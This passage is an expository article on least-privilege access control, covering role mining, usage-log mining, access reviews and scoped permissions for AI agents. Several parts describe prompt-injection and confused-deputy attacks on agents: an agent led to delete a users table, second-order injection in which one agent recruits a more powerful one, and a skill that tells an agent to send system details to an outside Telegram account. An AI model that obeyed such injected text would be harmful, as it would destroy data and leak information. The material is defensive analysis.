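UPA is the original matrix, URA assigns users to roles, RPA assigns permissions to roles, and k is the number of roles. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words, user i has permission j if at least one of the user's roles contains it.

Finding the smallest number of roles is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even getting close to the minimum is hard in the worst case. Real matrices are easier, and Ene and colleagues found the exact minimum for all nine of their datasets. The largest, with 185,294 grants, took 29 minutes. They also developed a faster method that used 2% more roles than necessary on average.

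### Finding the roles by hand

Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, in *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, describe a simple algorithm that looks for a small set of roles without guaranteeing the smallest:

1. List the candidate roles. These are each user's full set of permissions and the set that each pair of users has in common.
2. For each candidate, find all the users who hold every permission in it. Count how many of their grants the role would cover that no chosen role covers yet.
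3. Choose the candidate with the highest count.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen roles cover every grant.

The five employees produce five different candidates.

| Candidate role | Users who qualify | Grants covered at the start | New grants covered after choosing the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| View and edit customers | Ana, Ben, Cara | 6 | – |
| View invoices, issue refunds | Cara, Dev, Eli | 6 | – |
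| All four of the above | Cara | 4 | 0 |
| View, edit and delete customers | Ana | 3 | 1 |
| View invoices, issue refunds, export invoices | Eli | 3 | 1 |

The first two candidates tie, covering six grants each. They don't overlap, so the algorithm chooses one and then the other, and together they cover 12 of the 14 grants. Only Ana's right to delete and Eli's right to export remain, and each needs another role.

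| Mined role | Permissions | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Support | View and edit customers | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Billing | View invoices, issue refunds | Cara, Dev, Eli |
| Support with deletion | View, edit and delete customers | Ana |
| Billing with export | View invoices, issue refunds, export invoices | Eli |

No smaller set of roles would work, because four of the grants each need a separate role: Ben's right to view customers, Dev's right to view invoices, Ana's right to delete and Eli's right to export. A single role could cover two of these grants only if both users held both permissions, and no two of these users do.

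### Why exact role mining removes nothing

Combining the four roles gives back all 14 grants, including Ana's right to delete, so the algorithm has worked correctly. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) calls preserving the original authorisations "a basic soundness requirement". Even after a perfect solution, then, an agent that signs in as Ana could do as much damage as before if compromised.

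Exact mining can also spread the excess. Ana's leftover permission now belongs to an official role, and the next person who receives that role will be able to delete customers too. Vaidya and colleagues give a similar example with four users and five permissions. Two roles were enough to describe the accurate records. After they introduced four errors, exact mining needed three roles and reproduced every error.

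The mined roles may still help someone find excess access, because a role with only one user stands out. One of Ene and colleagues' datasets covered 3,485 outside users of Hewlett-Packard's network. About four-fifths of its 398 roles had a single user, and the researchers suggest checking these for exceptional or mistaken access, but that means investigating roughly 320 roles. In another dataset, 35 users needed 34 roles, so role mining would only have added a layer of administration. In practice, the biggest barrier the researchers met was customers' refusal to adopt roles they couldn't understand.

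### Treating rare permissions as mistakes

Approximate role mining can remove access because it doesn't have to reproduce every grant. In the version that Vaidya and colleagues tested, an administrator sets a tolerance, δ, for the share of grants that the roles may leave out. If the company lets the roles omit two of its 14 grants, the algorithm stops after choosing the support and billing roles. The matrix doesn't show which grants people need, so Ana loses her right to delete, as the company wanted, but Eli also loses his right to export, which he will need in December.

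The method also assumes that excess permissions are rare. Suppose Ben's manager had set up his account by copying Ana's, as bank managers did in the Dartmouth study. Two people could then delete customers, but only Eli could export invoices. With a tolerance of one grant, the algorithm would let both people keep the right to delete and remove Eli's right to export.

Vaidya and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial data so they could compare its output with the correct answer. They generated matrices for 100 or 200 users from known roles, added random errors and mined the result for roles. The algorithm did best when the tolerance matched the actual share of errors. At reasonable error levels it fixed more mistakes than it made, but too high a tolerance made the results worse. A company doesn't know its share of errors, and errors from copying colleagues' permissions aren't random.

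The researchers also tried the method on nine real datasets, but had no record of which grants were wrong. In almost all of them, about 40% of the roles covered 90% of the grants. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that administrators examine the remaining grants individually. This is better than removing them automatically, because an administrator can ask Eli why he needs to export invoices.

Another version fixes the number of roles and looks for the closest match to the original matrix. The result can give people permissions they never had or remove ones they did have. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) separates these errors, treating an added permission as a possible security problem and a lost one as an availability problem. An administrator can choose which errors to allow for each user. The company could protect all of Eli's access and let the algorithm reduce Ana's, but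 someone would already have to know which of them needed their unusual permission.

Probabilistic methods assume that a hidden set of roles produced most of the grants and that the rest are exceptions. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) estimates those roles and leaves the grants that don't fit as "residuals". Its method can also use business information about employees, such as their departments. A permission that is common in billing may then look odd when a support worker holds it. An excess permission that a whole department shares will still look normal.

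### Mining what people use

Usage logs are better evidence about Ana because they show that she no longer deletes anything. Molloy, Park and Chari (2012), in *Generative models for access control policies*, mined roles from logs instead of grants. Their patent application, *Role Mining With User Attribution Using Generative Models* (Chari, Molloy and Park, 2012), describes using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical technique for finding topics in a collection of documents. Here, each user's log is a document and each role is a topic. Someone like Cara, whose log mixes support and billing work, would probably get both roles.

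Molloy and colleagues scored their results with a formula that adds up both kinds of error:

λ-distance = under-grants + λ × over-grants

An under-grant is a needed permission that the policy withholds, and an over-grant is an unneeded one that it gives. The number λ is the weight of an over-grant relative to an under-grant. If the company keeps all 14 grants, it has one over-grant and a distance of λ, while removing both unusual permissions leaves one under-grant and a distance of 1. Removing both therefore scores better only if λ is greater than 1, meaning that the company considers an unneeded permission worse than a missing one. A hospital might reasonably consider the missing one worse. The formula also counts an unneeded right to delete the same as an unneeded right to view, unless someone adds severity weights.

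In *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, Sanders and Yue (2018) accept that access policies will always be imperfect and must balance the two errors. In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (2019), they measured both errors on 4.7 million logged actions by 38 people over 16 months. The log is unusually informative because these people had full permissions in a software company's Amazon cloud account, so it includes actions that narrower permissions would have blocked.

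The researchers' method produces attribute-based rules instead of roles. The attributes include who the user is, which operation they request and where they connect from. The researchers mined rules from one period, usually 30 days, and tested them on the next. They counted an under-grant when the rules would have denied something a person did, and an over-grant when the rules allowed something nobody did.

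The attribute rules scored 0.9973 on a summary measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple role-based method that granted whatever people had used during the first period scored 0.9269. With 30 days of data, the attribute rules correctly allowed more than the role-based method did with 120 days.

These scores make the problem look closer to solved than it is. The over-grant rate is the share of unused combinations of attributes that a policy allows, and the study had at least 1.5 billion possible combinations. A rate of 0.1% would mean allowing about 1.5 million unneeded ones. The test also counts a permission as unneeded if nobody used it in the following period, so Eli's right to export would count as an error in every month except December.

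A month of logs can miss many of the operations a user performs. The average active user performed 66 different operations in the first month and 168 over the full 16 months. The comparison isn't exact, because more people were active over the longer period, but it suggests that people regularly need permissions they didn't use the month before.

### Tools that propose removals

A company that already has access policies may prefer to trim them rather than start again with new roles. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues built IAM-PolicyRefiner at Amazon Web Services to do this (*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, 2024). The tool keeps a policy's structure and narrows each part as far as it can while still allowing every logged request. In their example, a policy lets teaching assistants use any operation whose name begins with "Get" on any file in a class's storage. In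 the logs, they only download files from the autumn folder, so the tool limits them to downloading files from that folder.

The researchers tried it on 11 roles from four Amazon accounts, using three months of logs. On average, it removed 76% of the operations a role allowed. Based on the counts for each role, the reductions ranged from 43% to 99%.

To look for under-grants, the researchers refined each policy using only the first part of its log, then checked what share of the requests in the full log it allowed. One role's policy allowed only 62% of the requests when refined on the first 10% of the log, but every policy allowed all of them when refined on the first half. This is encouraging, but three months of logs can't show whether a policy would block work done once a year. The researchers' colleagues volunteered the roles, and Amazon describes them as serving repetitive or temporary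 tasks, so the roles may be more predictable than an employee's whole job.

A second version of the tool starts from a list of operations that a role hasn't used for 180 days and adds a rule forbidding them. At first the rule forbade everything, because the unused operations came from different services and their names had nothing in common, so the only pattern that covered them all was a wildcard. After the researchers made the patterns more precise, the tool reduced the number of operations allowed by six roles by 57% on average.

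### Errors in the logs and in handwritten rules

Software that learns permissions from access logs will treat past misuse as legitimate need. If an employee regularly looks up her neighbours' records, the software will preserve her access to them. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, which they consider reasonable because companies often run an application privately before releasing it. That assumption is less reasonable for logs from staff who have used a system for years.

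Agents may make this problem worse. When an agent signs in as its user, the log may show its actions as the user's. If the agent switches to a more powerful tool after an error, or obeys an instruction in a malicious email, the mining software could classify that access as necessary for the user's job. Separating the agent's actions from the user's before mining would help, if the log records the difference.

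Logs also preserve old arrangements. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) point out in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* that logs reflect manual changes and settings that nobody documented. Their tool, LANTERN, mines rules from the logs and uses a language model to explain them in ordinary business language so that managers can correct them. This addresses the complaint that roles are incomprehensible, but managers who approve removals also make mistakes.

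A company might try to limit the damage from bad role mining by listing requests that the system must always refuse. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) tested such lists against five public access policies. One of the researchers and three language models each turned the policies' written restrictions into rules. Even among the rules that faithfully copied an explicit restriction, 50% to 70% would have blocked access that the full policy allows.

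The usual cause was an exception elsewhere in the policy. For example, one section might say that only billing staff may issue refunds, while another lets support supervisors refund small amounts. If no one had checked the lists, they would have withheld between 16% and 78% of the access the policies grant. The researchers found these errors by comparing each rule with every possible request. Existing software can do a similar check when there are too many requests to list.

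They also found that the two most common ways of ranking mined rules can produce a set that denies all access. Rules that allow access had much less support in the data than rules that deny it, so a short list of the top-ranked rules contained only denials in all 24 of their tests. This is an extreme case of losing rare but necessary access.

Some excess access will remain after any clean-up. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati describe OPMonitor, which looks for this excess by comparing permissions with a baseline inferred from logs. It can find problems that a policy check missed because nobody thought to look for them, but its baseline may include past misuse.

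Researchers have few ways to test how well these methods work on ordinary employees, because companies rarely publish their policies or logs. According to Kern, even companies themselves usually have no structured record of the access people are supposed to have. Without one, it is hard to tell how many of the removals a tool proposes are correct.

### An agent with a mined role

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried role mining on records of agents' own tool use. They ran four models from 2024 on 325 simulated tasks with 160 tools. A standard role-mining method reduced the average number of tools per role from 45.7 to 21.4, but the share of tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 64.2%. An attacker who took over the most useful tool in a role could still reach 58.6% of the high-risk tools. A method designed to tolerate errors in the records reduced the average to 19.0 tools per role,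 but the same kind of attacker could reach 61.7% of the high-risk tools.

Both methods dropped tools that tasks needed only occasionally and kept dangerous ones that agents used often. Frequent use didn't always mean that a tool was necessary. In one type of task, agents had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. They searched the logs with terminal commands in 31% of runs, but taking the terminal away made no measurable difference because they could read a copy of the logs instead. Removing the tool that read the copy cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

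A company can repeat this experiment with an agent by removing a tool and running the task again in a test environment, which is hard to do with an employee. The exact figures may not carry over to real systems, since the tools were simulated and the researchers were comparing role mining with their own system.

Mining may also be harder for agents than for older software. Sanders and Yue left software accounts out of their study because they behaved so consistently that accurate policies were easy to derive from their logs. An agent chooses its own actions, so its logs may be a poorer guide to the permissions it will need. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a related assumption in role-based access, that code running under a role will behave as expected for that role.

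Even a perfectly accurate role gives an agent more access than it needs for most tasks, because a role covers the whole job. If the company removes Ana's right to delete, her agent can still edit every customer record while it answers a question that requires reading only one. Cara's agent can issue refunds while it corrects a customer's address.

For the account manager in the blast radius calculation, mining 90 days of usage could reduce her agent's weighted total from 150 to 27, but drafting one reply needs only 4. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because her role would also have to include permissions that only her colleagues use.

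## Cleaning up user permissions with access reviews

Role-mining software can show that only Ana can delete customers and only Eli can export invoices, but it can't determine whether either of them still needs to. In an access review, a company asks someone who might know, usually the employee's manager or the person responsible for the application. Reviews should be better than software at separating excess permissions from rare but necessary ones, but at one large company, reviewers revoked barely 1% of the permissions on their lists.

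### How a review works

A typical review has five steps:

1. An administrator chooses which applications, accounts and permissions to cover.
2. The company assigns a reviewer to each item. A manager knows what the employee does, while the application's owner knows what the permission allows.
3. The reviewer confirms or revokes each permission on the list.
4. An administrator or a program removes the revoked permissions from the application.
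5. The company keeps a record of each decision and removal for its auditors.

Zluri, which sells software for managing access, asked security leaders with partly or fully automated reviews which steps they had automated. Removing permissions was the least commonly automated step, and nearly half still did it by hand. After a reviewer decides to remove a permission, an agent can keep using it until someone carries out the decision.

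Many companies hold reviews because regulators or auditors expect them. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) names the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on financial reporting, the Basel III banking standards, Germany's MaRisk rules on risk management in banks, and HIPAA, the US law on health data. An auditor can easily check that reviewers decided on every item, but it is harder to check whether they decided correctly. Microsoft says reviews are "often a checkbox exercise".

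A review that covers only employees' accounts will miss agents that sign in with service accounts. Even when a review includes those accounts, the reviewer may have no suitable role to compare their permissions with. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a consumer-finance company whose reviews found service-account permissions that no role justified. The company's roles were designed for human employees with defined duties, and an agent with a short, limited task didn't fit any of them.

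### What counts as an improvement

Baumer and colleagues define a review as a step from one table of needed and granted permissions to another. The reviewer can only revoke, so each decision either leaves a permission where it is or moves it from "granted" to "not granted". They judge the result with two measures:

excess share = unneeded permissions granted ÷ all permissions granted

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of needed permissions granted + share of unneeded permissions withheld)

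A review is an improvement if it lowers the excess share without lowering balanced accuracy. The role-mining example shows why both conditions matter. Its five employees had 14 of 30 possible permissions, and only Ana's right to delete was excess.

| | Before the review | After revoking Ana's right to delete | After also revoking Eli's right to export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and granted | 13 | 13 | 12 |
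| Needed but not granted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not needed but granted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not needed and not granted | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Excess share | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.1% | 100% | 96.2% |

Revoking both permissions brings the excess share to zero but leaves balanced accuracy lower than before the review, because Eli can no longer do part of his job. Few companies have a record of the access each user needs, which this table requires, so they usually know only how many permissions their reviewers revoked.

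### How much reviewers remove

Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations is excess. Their average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers recruited the specialists, all based in Germany, through personal and professional contacts. Six were consultants, whose clients may have more trouble with access than most companies do. The figure is an informed guess, but it takes into account whether users need their permissions, which usage data can't measure.

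*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll et al., 2021), reprinted in Kern's dissertation, has the best figures on what reviewers remove. It covers one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, about 84 each, covering 10,891 employees and 13 applications. They confirmed 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 1.2% (887, or about one per reviewer) and gave no answer for the other 4.8%.

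A low revocation rate may reflect either very good controls or tired reviewers, according to Schira's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* (2018). This company reviewed its access regularly, so earlier reviews may already have removed the obvious excess.

Groll and colleagues looked for wrong decisions by training a small statistical model on each reviewer's choices. For every permission a reviewer had kept, the other reviewers' models voted on whether to keep it, and models trained on a larger number of similar cases counted for more. In one application with 36,181 decisions, the method flagged 33 decisions to keep a permission. Experts at the two companies in the study confirmed that 30 of them were wrong.

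These 30 are a minimum. The researchers had set the method to report only strong suspicions, and because it learned from the reviewers, it would probably miss mistakes that most of them made. Some errors came from haste or pressing the wrong button, and others from asking the wrong person. For example, two employees had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew this and revoked the permissions on her list, but a system administrator who hadn't heard confirmed the rest.

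If 22.8% of this company's permissions were excess and every revocation was correct, the review removed about 5% of the excess (1.2 ÷ 22.8). But the 22.8% comes from the specialists' description of organisations in general, and nobody measured the excess at this company.

### What repeated reviews achieve

Removing 5% of the excess might be enough if the company repeats the review often and stops granting unneeded access. Suppose each review removes the same share, r, of the excess that remains. After n reviews, with no new excess, the amount left is:

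E(n) = E(0) × (1 − r)^n

With r at 5.3%, halving the excess takes 13 reviews, which is a little over three years of quarterly reviews or 13 years of annual ones. It takes 10 reviews if the true excess share was one standard deviation below the specialists' estimate, at 16.4%, and 17 if it was one standard deviation above. Later reviews could remove a smaller share than earlier ones, because reviewers will probably catch the obvious cases first.

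Companies also keep granting new access. If g unneeded permissions arrive between one review and the next, then:

E(n + 1) = (1 − r) × E(n) + g

The excess levels off at E = g ÷ r, where each review removes as many excess permissions as were added since the last one (r × E = g). The table shows this level, counted just before each review, for a company that starts with 1,000 permissions.

| New excess permissions per cycle | Excess settles at, if each review removes 5.3% | Excess settles at, if each review removes 50% |
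|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 6 |
| 6 | 114 | 12 |
| 12 | 228 | 24 |
| 24 | 456 | 48 |

A company whose excess stays at 228 per 1,000 must be adding 12 unneeded permissions per cycle, as many as its reviewers remove. The excess would grow if the company stopped its reviews, even though they look useless because the excess never falls.

Granting half as much unneeded access lowers the final level of excess permissions as much as doubling the share that reviewers catch. Doubling the share caught works faster, because the excess gets halfway to its final level in about 6 reviews instead of 13. The consultancy KPMG recommends preventing excess when access is first granted, so that reviews can confirm that access is in order instead of cleaning up excess.

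### Why reviewers confirm almost everything

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed practitioners and found five difficulties with access reviews: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases.

A manager might see a permission called "CRM_CUST_D4" and not know that it allows the employee to delete customers, so the safer guess is that the employee needs it. The manager also has a department to run, and a large company may not finish one review before the next begins. According to Baumer and colleagues, some companies hold extra reviews in case too few people take part in one, which adds to the work that discouraged them in the first place. Exceptions also make simple rules unreliable. For example, an employee with unusual permissions may be covering for a colleague on leave.

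Reviewers also know that people notice a missing permission much sooner than an extra one. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer who revokes a necessary permission is solely responsible, while one who confirms an excessive permission shares the blame with everyone who approved it before. People who approve an agent's actions one prompt at a time experience a similar fatigue.

A clearer display solves only part of this problem. Jaferian and colleagues designed a review screen called AuthzMap and tested it against two commercial products with 340 participants. With AuthzMap, participants worked more efficiently on five of seven tasks, but their accuracy improved on only one and fell on another.

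### The experiment with preselected answers

Baumer and colleagues tested whether reviewers would revoke more if the software had already ticked "revoke". Their 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security at a German university, managed an invented marketing department with three teams. A one-page description of each team's work contained everything they needed to judge 160 permissions, of which 80 were excess. The researchers randomly assigned 34 people to each of three versions of the software, which preselected "keep" for every permission, "revoke" for every permission, or nothing.

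The table gives averages per person. The split between excess and needed permissions follows from the published averages for revocations and balanced accuracy.

| Preselected answer | Permissions revoked | Of these, excess | Of these, needed | Balanced accuracy | Minutes | Frustration (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 60 | 8 | 91.9% | 26 | 0.5 |
| Keep | 66.1 | 59 | 7 | 92.3% | 19 | −0.2 |
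| Revoke | 77.2 | 64 | 13 | 89.4% | 21 | −0.6 |

Preselecting "revoke" led people to revoke about ten more permissions than people who started with no answer selected, but about half of the extra revocations were mistakes. Balanced accuracy fell because a wrong revocation lowers it about four times as much as a correct one raises it, since the department needed only 80 permissions and didn't need 312 others.

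The groups differed statistically significantly in revocations and frustration but not in balanced accuracy, so the "revoke" group's lower accuracy could be due to chance. The researchers don't list time among the significant differences either.

The researchers also write that the "revoke" group removed fewer excess permissions than the group with no preselected answer, based on its higher average excess share afterwards (22.9% against 21.0%). Their other averages imply that the "revoke" group removed more (64 against 60). The discrepancy may come from how they scored one person in the "revoke" group who revoked all 160 permissions, leaving none from which to calculate an excess share.

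Whether preselecting "revoke" is worthwhile depends on what the permissions do, which balanced accuracy doesn't measure. Losing five needed permissions may be acceptable in order to remove five more excess ones if the excess ones include the right to delete customers and employees can get a lost permission back within minutes. Baumer and colleagues consider some wrong revocations tolerable because confirming an excess permission gives it official approval.

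Across all three groups, participants caught about 61 of the 80 excess permissions, or 76%, compared with the rough estimate of 5% at the European company. They had a short list, clear descriptions and no colleague who would complain. Half of the permissions on their list were also excess, probably a far higher share than real managers see. Even with these advantages and all the necessary information, they missed almost a quarter of the excess permissions.

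Most people who took longer did no better, but the six who finished within six minutes averaged a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, below the 87.2% they would have scored by doing nothing.

### Recommendations from software

A program that uses information about each employee can do better than preselecting the same answer for everyone. To estimate how much this might help, Baumer and colleagues regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer happened to be right. Balanced accuracy was 93.1% when it was right and 88.5% when it was wrong. Even when the software correctly preselected "revoke" for all 80 excess permissions, people kept about 16 of them.

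Microsoft's ordinary access reviews have a setting that recommends approving access for anyone who has signed in within the last 30 days and denying it for everyone else, according to ManageEngine's *How to manage permissions using access reviews in Microsoft Entra ID*. This catches abandoned accounts, but the support worker signs in every day, so the setting would recommend keeping her access, including her right to delete.

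Microsoft also tried an AI agent that talked reviewers through their decisions in Microsoft Teams. According to Microsoft's *Access Review Agent*, a fixed scoring formula recommended approval or denial, and a language model wrote the explanation. The score was based on sign-ins, how closely a user resembled others with the same access, whether the user had left or moved, past requests and earlier review decisions. It didn't include which operations the user had used, and because it included earlier decisions, one careless approval could contribute to a recommendation to approve again. The agent handled at most 35 decisions per review. After customer feedback, Microsoft decided against a general release and scheduled the preview's removal for 27 March 2026.

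An Okta feature uses a language model to summarise a user's access and recommend whether it should continue. Okta's *Identity Governance* (2025) warns that the summaries may overstate or understate the risk, and that this is more likely when a user has complicated permissions or many applications. Those users' agents could do the most damage if compromised. Okta doesn't publish accuracy figures because, it says, attackers could exploit them.

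The nearest independent evidence concerns smartphone permissions. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), about 60% of users who had been more permissive than the language model switched to its stricter answer after reading its reasons. A model might similarly persuade a manager to revoke more permissions. But the manager would need to know when the model was wrong, and many managers understand a label like "CRM_CUST_D4" less well than those users understood their own phones.

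### Designing a better review

The most useful addition to a reviewer's list is the date the employee last used each permission. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes a tool in Amazon's cloud service that shows this for access policies. The list should cover at least 13 months, so that Eli's December exports appear, and should show an agent's actions separately from the user's own. The reviewer also needs a plain description of what each permission allows, shown next to the date.

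An access review should list the most dangerous permissions first, while the reviewer is still paying attention. The account manager in the blast radius calculation had used only one of her ten most dangerous permissions in 90 days. Her manager could consider the other nine carefully in a few minutes. Revoking all nine would lower her agent's weighted total from 150 to 123. A review that revoked 1.2% of her 100 permissions would remove about one, lowering the total by at most three points.

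Low-risk permissions need less attention. Schira suggests reviewing high-risk access every quarter and read-only access once a year, though a yearly review is suitable only for data whose disclosure would do little harm. He also recommends a review whenever someone changes jobs, because that is when a manager is most likely to know which permissions have become unnecessary. Baumer and colleagues propose preselecting "keep" for harmless software and "revoke" for critical access, such as access to servers. When the company already knows that access should end, for example because someone has left, it should remove the access automatically without waiting for a reviewer.

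A company can measure its own r by adding permissions that nobody needs, for example harmless test permissions, and counting how many the reviewers revoke. If they catch 10 out of 50, each review probably removes around 20% of similar excess permissions. Asking reviewers how well they think they did is also informative, because the students' own ratings tracked their accuracy fairly closely.

Automatic expiry leaves fewer excess permissions for reviews to catch. Suppose 12 new excess permissions arrive each quarter and every new grant lapses after a year unless someone renews it. If nobody renews the excess ones, there will be at most 48 at any time, compared with the 228 that would eventually build up under weak reviews alone. If people carelessly renew half of them each year, the number settles at about 96. Permissions granted before the policy began also need an expiry date, or they will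 never lapse.

The company also has to decide what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer. Microsoft's software can leave the access alone, remove it, approve it or follow its own recommendation, according to ManageEngine. At the European company, 3,461 permissions received no answer, almost four times as many as the reviewers revoked, so the setting for unanswered reviews could have changed more access than all the reviewers' decisions. Removing those permissions would have cut some excess access, but it would also have removed about 2,700 that were needed, if the specialists' estimate holds for the unanswered ones.

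Expiry and removal by default are therefore practical only if people can get access back easily. When a reviewer revokes Eli's right to export invoices, the system should keep a record of that permission so he can request it again in December, and someone should be available to approve his request the same day. For emergency permissions, such as restoring a backup, the company should set up and test a way to regain access before it revokes any of them. Reviewers have less reason to keep every permission they don't recognise if they know a mistake will take a colleague ten minutes to fix.

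## Giving the agent its own narrower permissions

Even after role mining and access reviews, an employee's account covers her whole job, and an agent that signs in with it can do everything the job involves. Her employer can instead give the agent its own identity and a short, fixed list of permissions. The employer then has to decide only what the agent needs, which is usually easier than deciding what the employee needs.

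### Setting a fixed scope

Microsoft published a procedure for this in July 2026. Suppose the account manager's company applies it to one agent that drafts replies to customers for all its account managers.

1. Create an identity that no person or other agent uses. Name an employee who answers for it, and write down what the agent may do and why. This agent drafts replies for an account manager to check and send.
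2. Build roles around small pieces of work instead of teams or job titles. One of Microsoft's examples is creating a draft ticket. The reply agent gets a role with three permissions: reading messages, reading customer records and saving drafts.
3. Limit the role by resource, by data and by operation. The agent can open the customer database but not the billing system. It can't read records labelled as confidential, and it can't send, export or delete anything.
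4. List the tools the agent may call and block the rest. If it needs to delete or export at all, require a person's approval.
5. Have every system check the agent's permissions on each call, so that a careless program earlier in the chain can't wave a request through.
6. Log the agent's identity, its role and scope, what it did to which resource, and which user it acted for.
7. Practise shutting the agent down, and check that this also cancels its existing tokens.

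The agent's weighted total falls from 150 to 4. Microsoft warns against replacing permission limits with prompts or assurances that "the agent will only do X". A malicious email that contradicts an instruction never to delete anything still can't widen the agent's permissions.

Only about a third of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had taken even the first step.

### Why the user's rights should still count

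An agent that serves every account manager needs access to all 5,000 customers, so even with few permissions it could do more damage than an agent limited to one account manager's 40. The remedy is to let the agent do only what both its scope and its current user's rights allow:

authority in a session = (agent's scope) ∩ (user's rights)

| What limits the agent | Weighted permissions | Customers within reach | Upper bound on damage |
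|---|---|---|---|
| The account manager's rights | 150 | 40 | 6,000 |
| The agent's own scope | 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Both | 4 | 40 | 160 |

Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes this rule for applications that act on a signed-in user's behalf. An administrator may give such an application permission to update every employee's profile, but the people who use it still can't update one another's.

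Unless an agent is limited to permissions that the user also has, people can use it to get what they couldn't get themselves. This is called the confused deputy problem. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own administrative rights. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with a shared programming assistant that can read all of a company's source code. Anyone who takes over a junior developer's account can ask the assistant for code that the developer isn't allowed to see.

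Comparing two lists of permissions may not be enough. According to *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a person's entitlement often depends on approvals, consent, ownership or the current version of a policy, which the company keeps in its business records. The request won't include these details, so the system that holds the data, or a check in front of it, has to look them up.

The problem also arises between agents. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that a security company warned that, under default settings in a ServiceNow product, a low-privileged agent could recruit a more powerful one to extract data. Limiting the second agent to the first agent's permissions would prevent this, but would leave little reason to call the second agent. Passing the original user's permissions along with the request at least keeps both agents within what that user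 may do.

An agent that runs overnight has no user whose rights could limit it. Its own scope must be narrow enough without help.

### A ceiling on later grants

Administrators can later widen an agent's narrow permissions unless the system sets a limit they can't override. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, sets such a limit by preventing administrators from making an agent a Global Administrator or giving it full control of all user accounts.

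This ceiling is rather high. The roles Microsoft lets agents hold include administrator of Exchange, which handles a company's email, and of SharePoint, which holds its shared documents, although Microsoft says agents can receive only lower-privileged roles. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) reports that the firm tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agents and succeeded with 944. It classed six of those as dangerous, and some had much the same effect as permissions Microsoft blocks. The firm found no limits on agents' roles in Azure. Microsoft says its list will change, but for now a company needs to set a lower ceiling of its own.

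In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system that limits the commands MCP servers can send to a database. An administrator sets each server program's maximum permission level to reading, writing or administering. The operating system inspects every command the program sends and blocks any above that level before it reaches the database. Because the check runs outside the server program, a compromised server can't simply skip it. Giving the database account more permissions later doesn't raise this maximum.

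In the researchers' demonstration, malicious text caused a reporting agent to delete a table of users, which its database account had permission to do. When the researchers limited the agent to read-only access, the deletion failed and the ordinary report still ran. They also tested 33 servers whose instructions asked for full control of the database, and every injected command that exceeded the permission limit failed. Checking commands against the limit reduced the median number of queries per second by 13.6%.

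The three levels give only coarse control. A read-only server can still read every table its account can open, so the database's own permissions have to protect confidential tables. The researchers considered only servers that run on the same computer as the database.

### How broad tools and skills are in practice

Companies often build agents from tools that outsiders wrote. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions. Of these servers, 1,438 (56%) called network functions, 1,237 (48%) called system functions, such as those that start other programs, 613 (24%) called file functions and 25 (1%) called memory functions.

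These figures show how much a compromised server might do, but they don't measure how often servers have more access than they need. Some access is necessary, as when a web-search tool uses the network. The researchers also report that the least popular projects (0 to 10 GitHub stars) accounted for 1,837 of the calls, but that total could be high because most servers have few stars.

Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring excess permissions by comparing the database access specified in each server's setup material with the operations in its code. For 207 of 254 servers (81.5%), the setup material specified a higher level of access than the code used. It specified full control for 47 servers, although 31 of those only read and added records. Administrators can grant less access than the material specifies, so the 81.5% figure doesn't measure how many servers actually receive too much.

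*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of written instructions and optional scripts that teach an agent a procedure. One skill tracks periods of concentrated work and charts them, but it also tells the agent to collect details of the user's computer and send them, with the report, to an outside Telegram account.

The researchers counted an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. To test the second condition, they ran each task once with the action and once without it, and had a language model judge whether the run without it still achieved the user's goal. By this method, 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) were over-privileged. In 55% of these, the agent executed something unnecessary, such as a command, and in the rest it collected or sent too much data.

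In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, the method wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 sound ones. At that rate, it would raise thousands of false alarms across the full collection. The researchers therefore checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that about 94% of all flagged skills were over-privileged.

The 9.6% and 81.5% figures don't show that skills are safer than database servers, because they measure different things. Ma and colleagues compared requested access with code. Wu and colleagues counted only the excess actions they could get an agent to perform, so a skill that never used its broad access would not appear in their figure.

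### A narrow job and a general assistant

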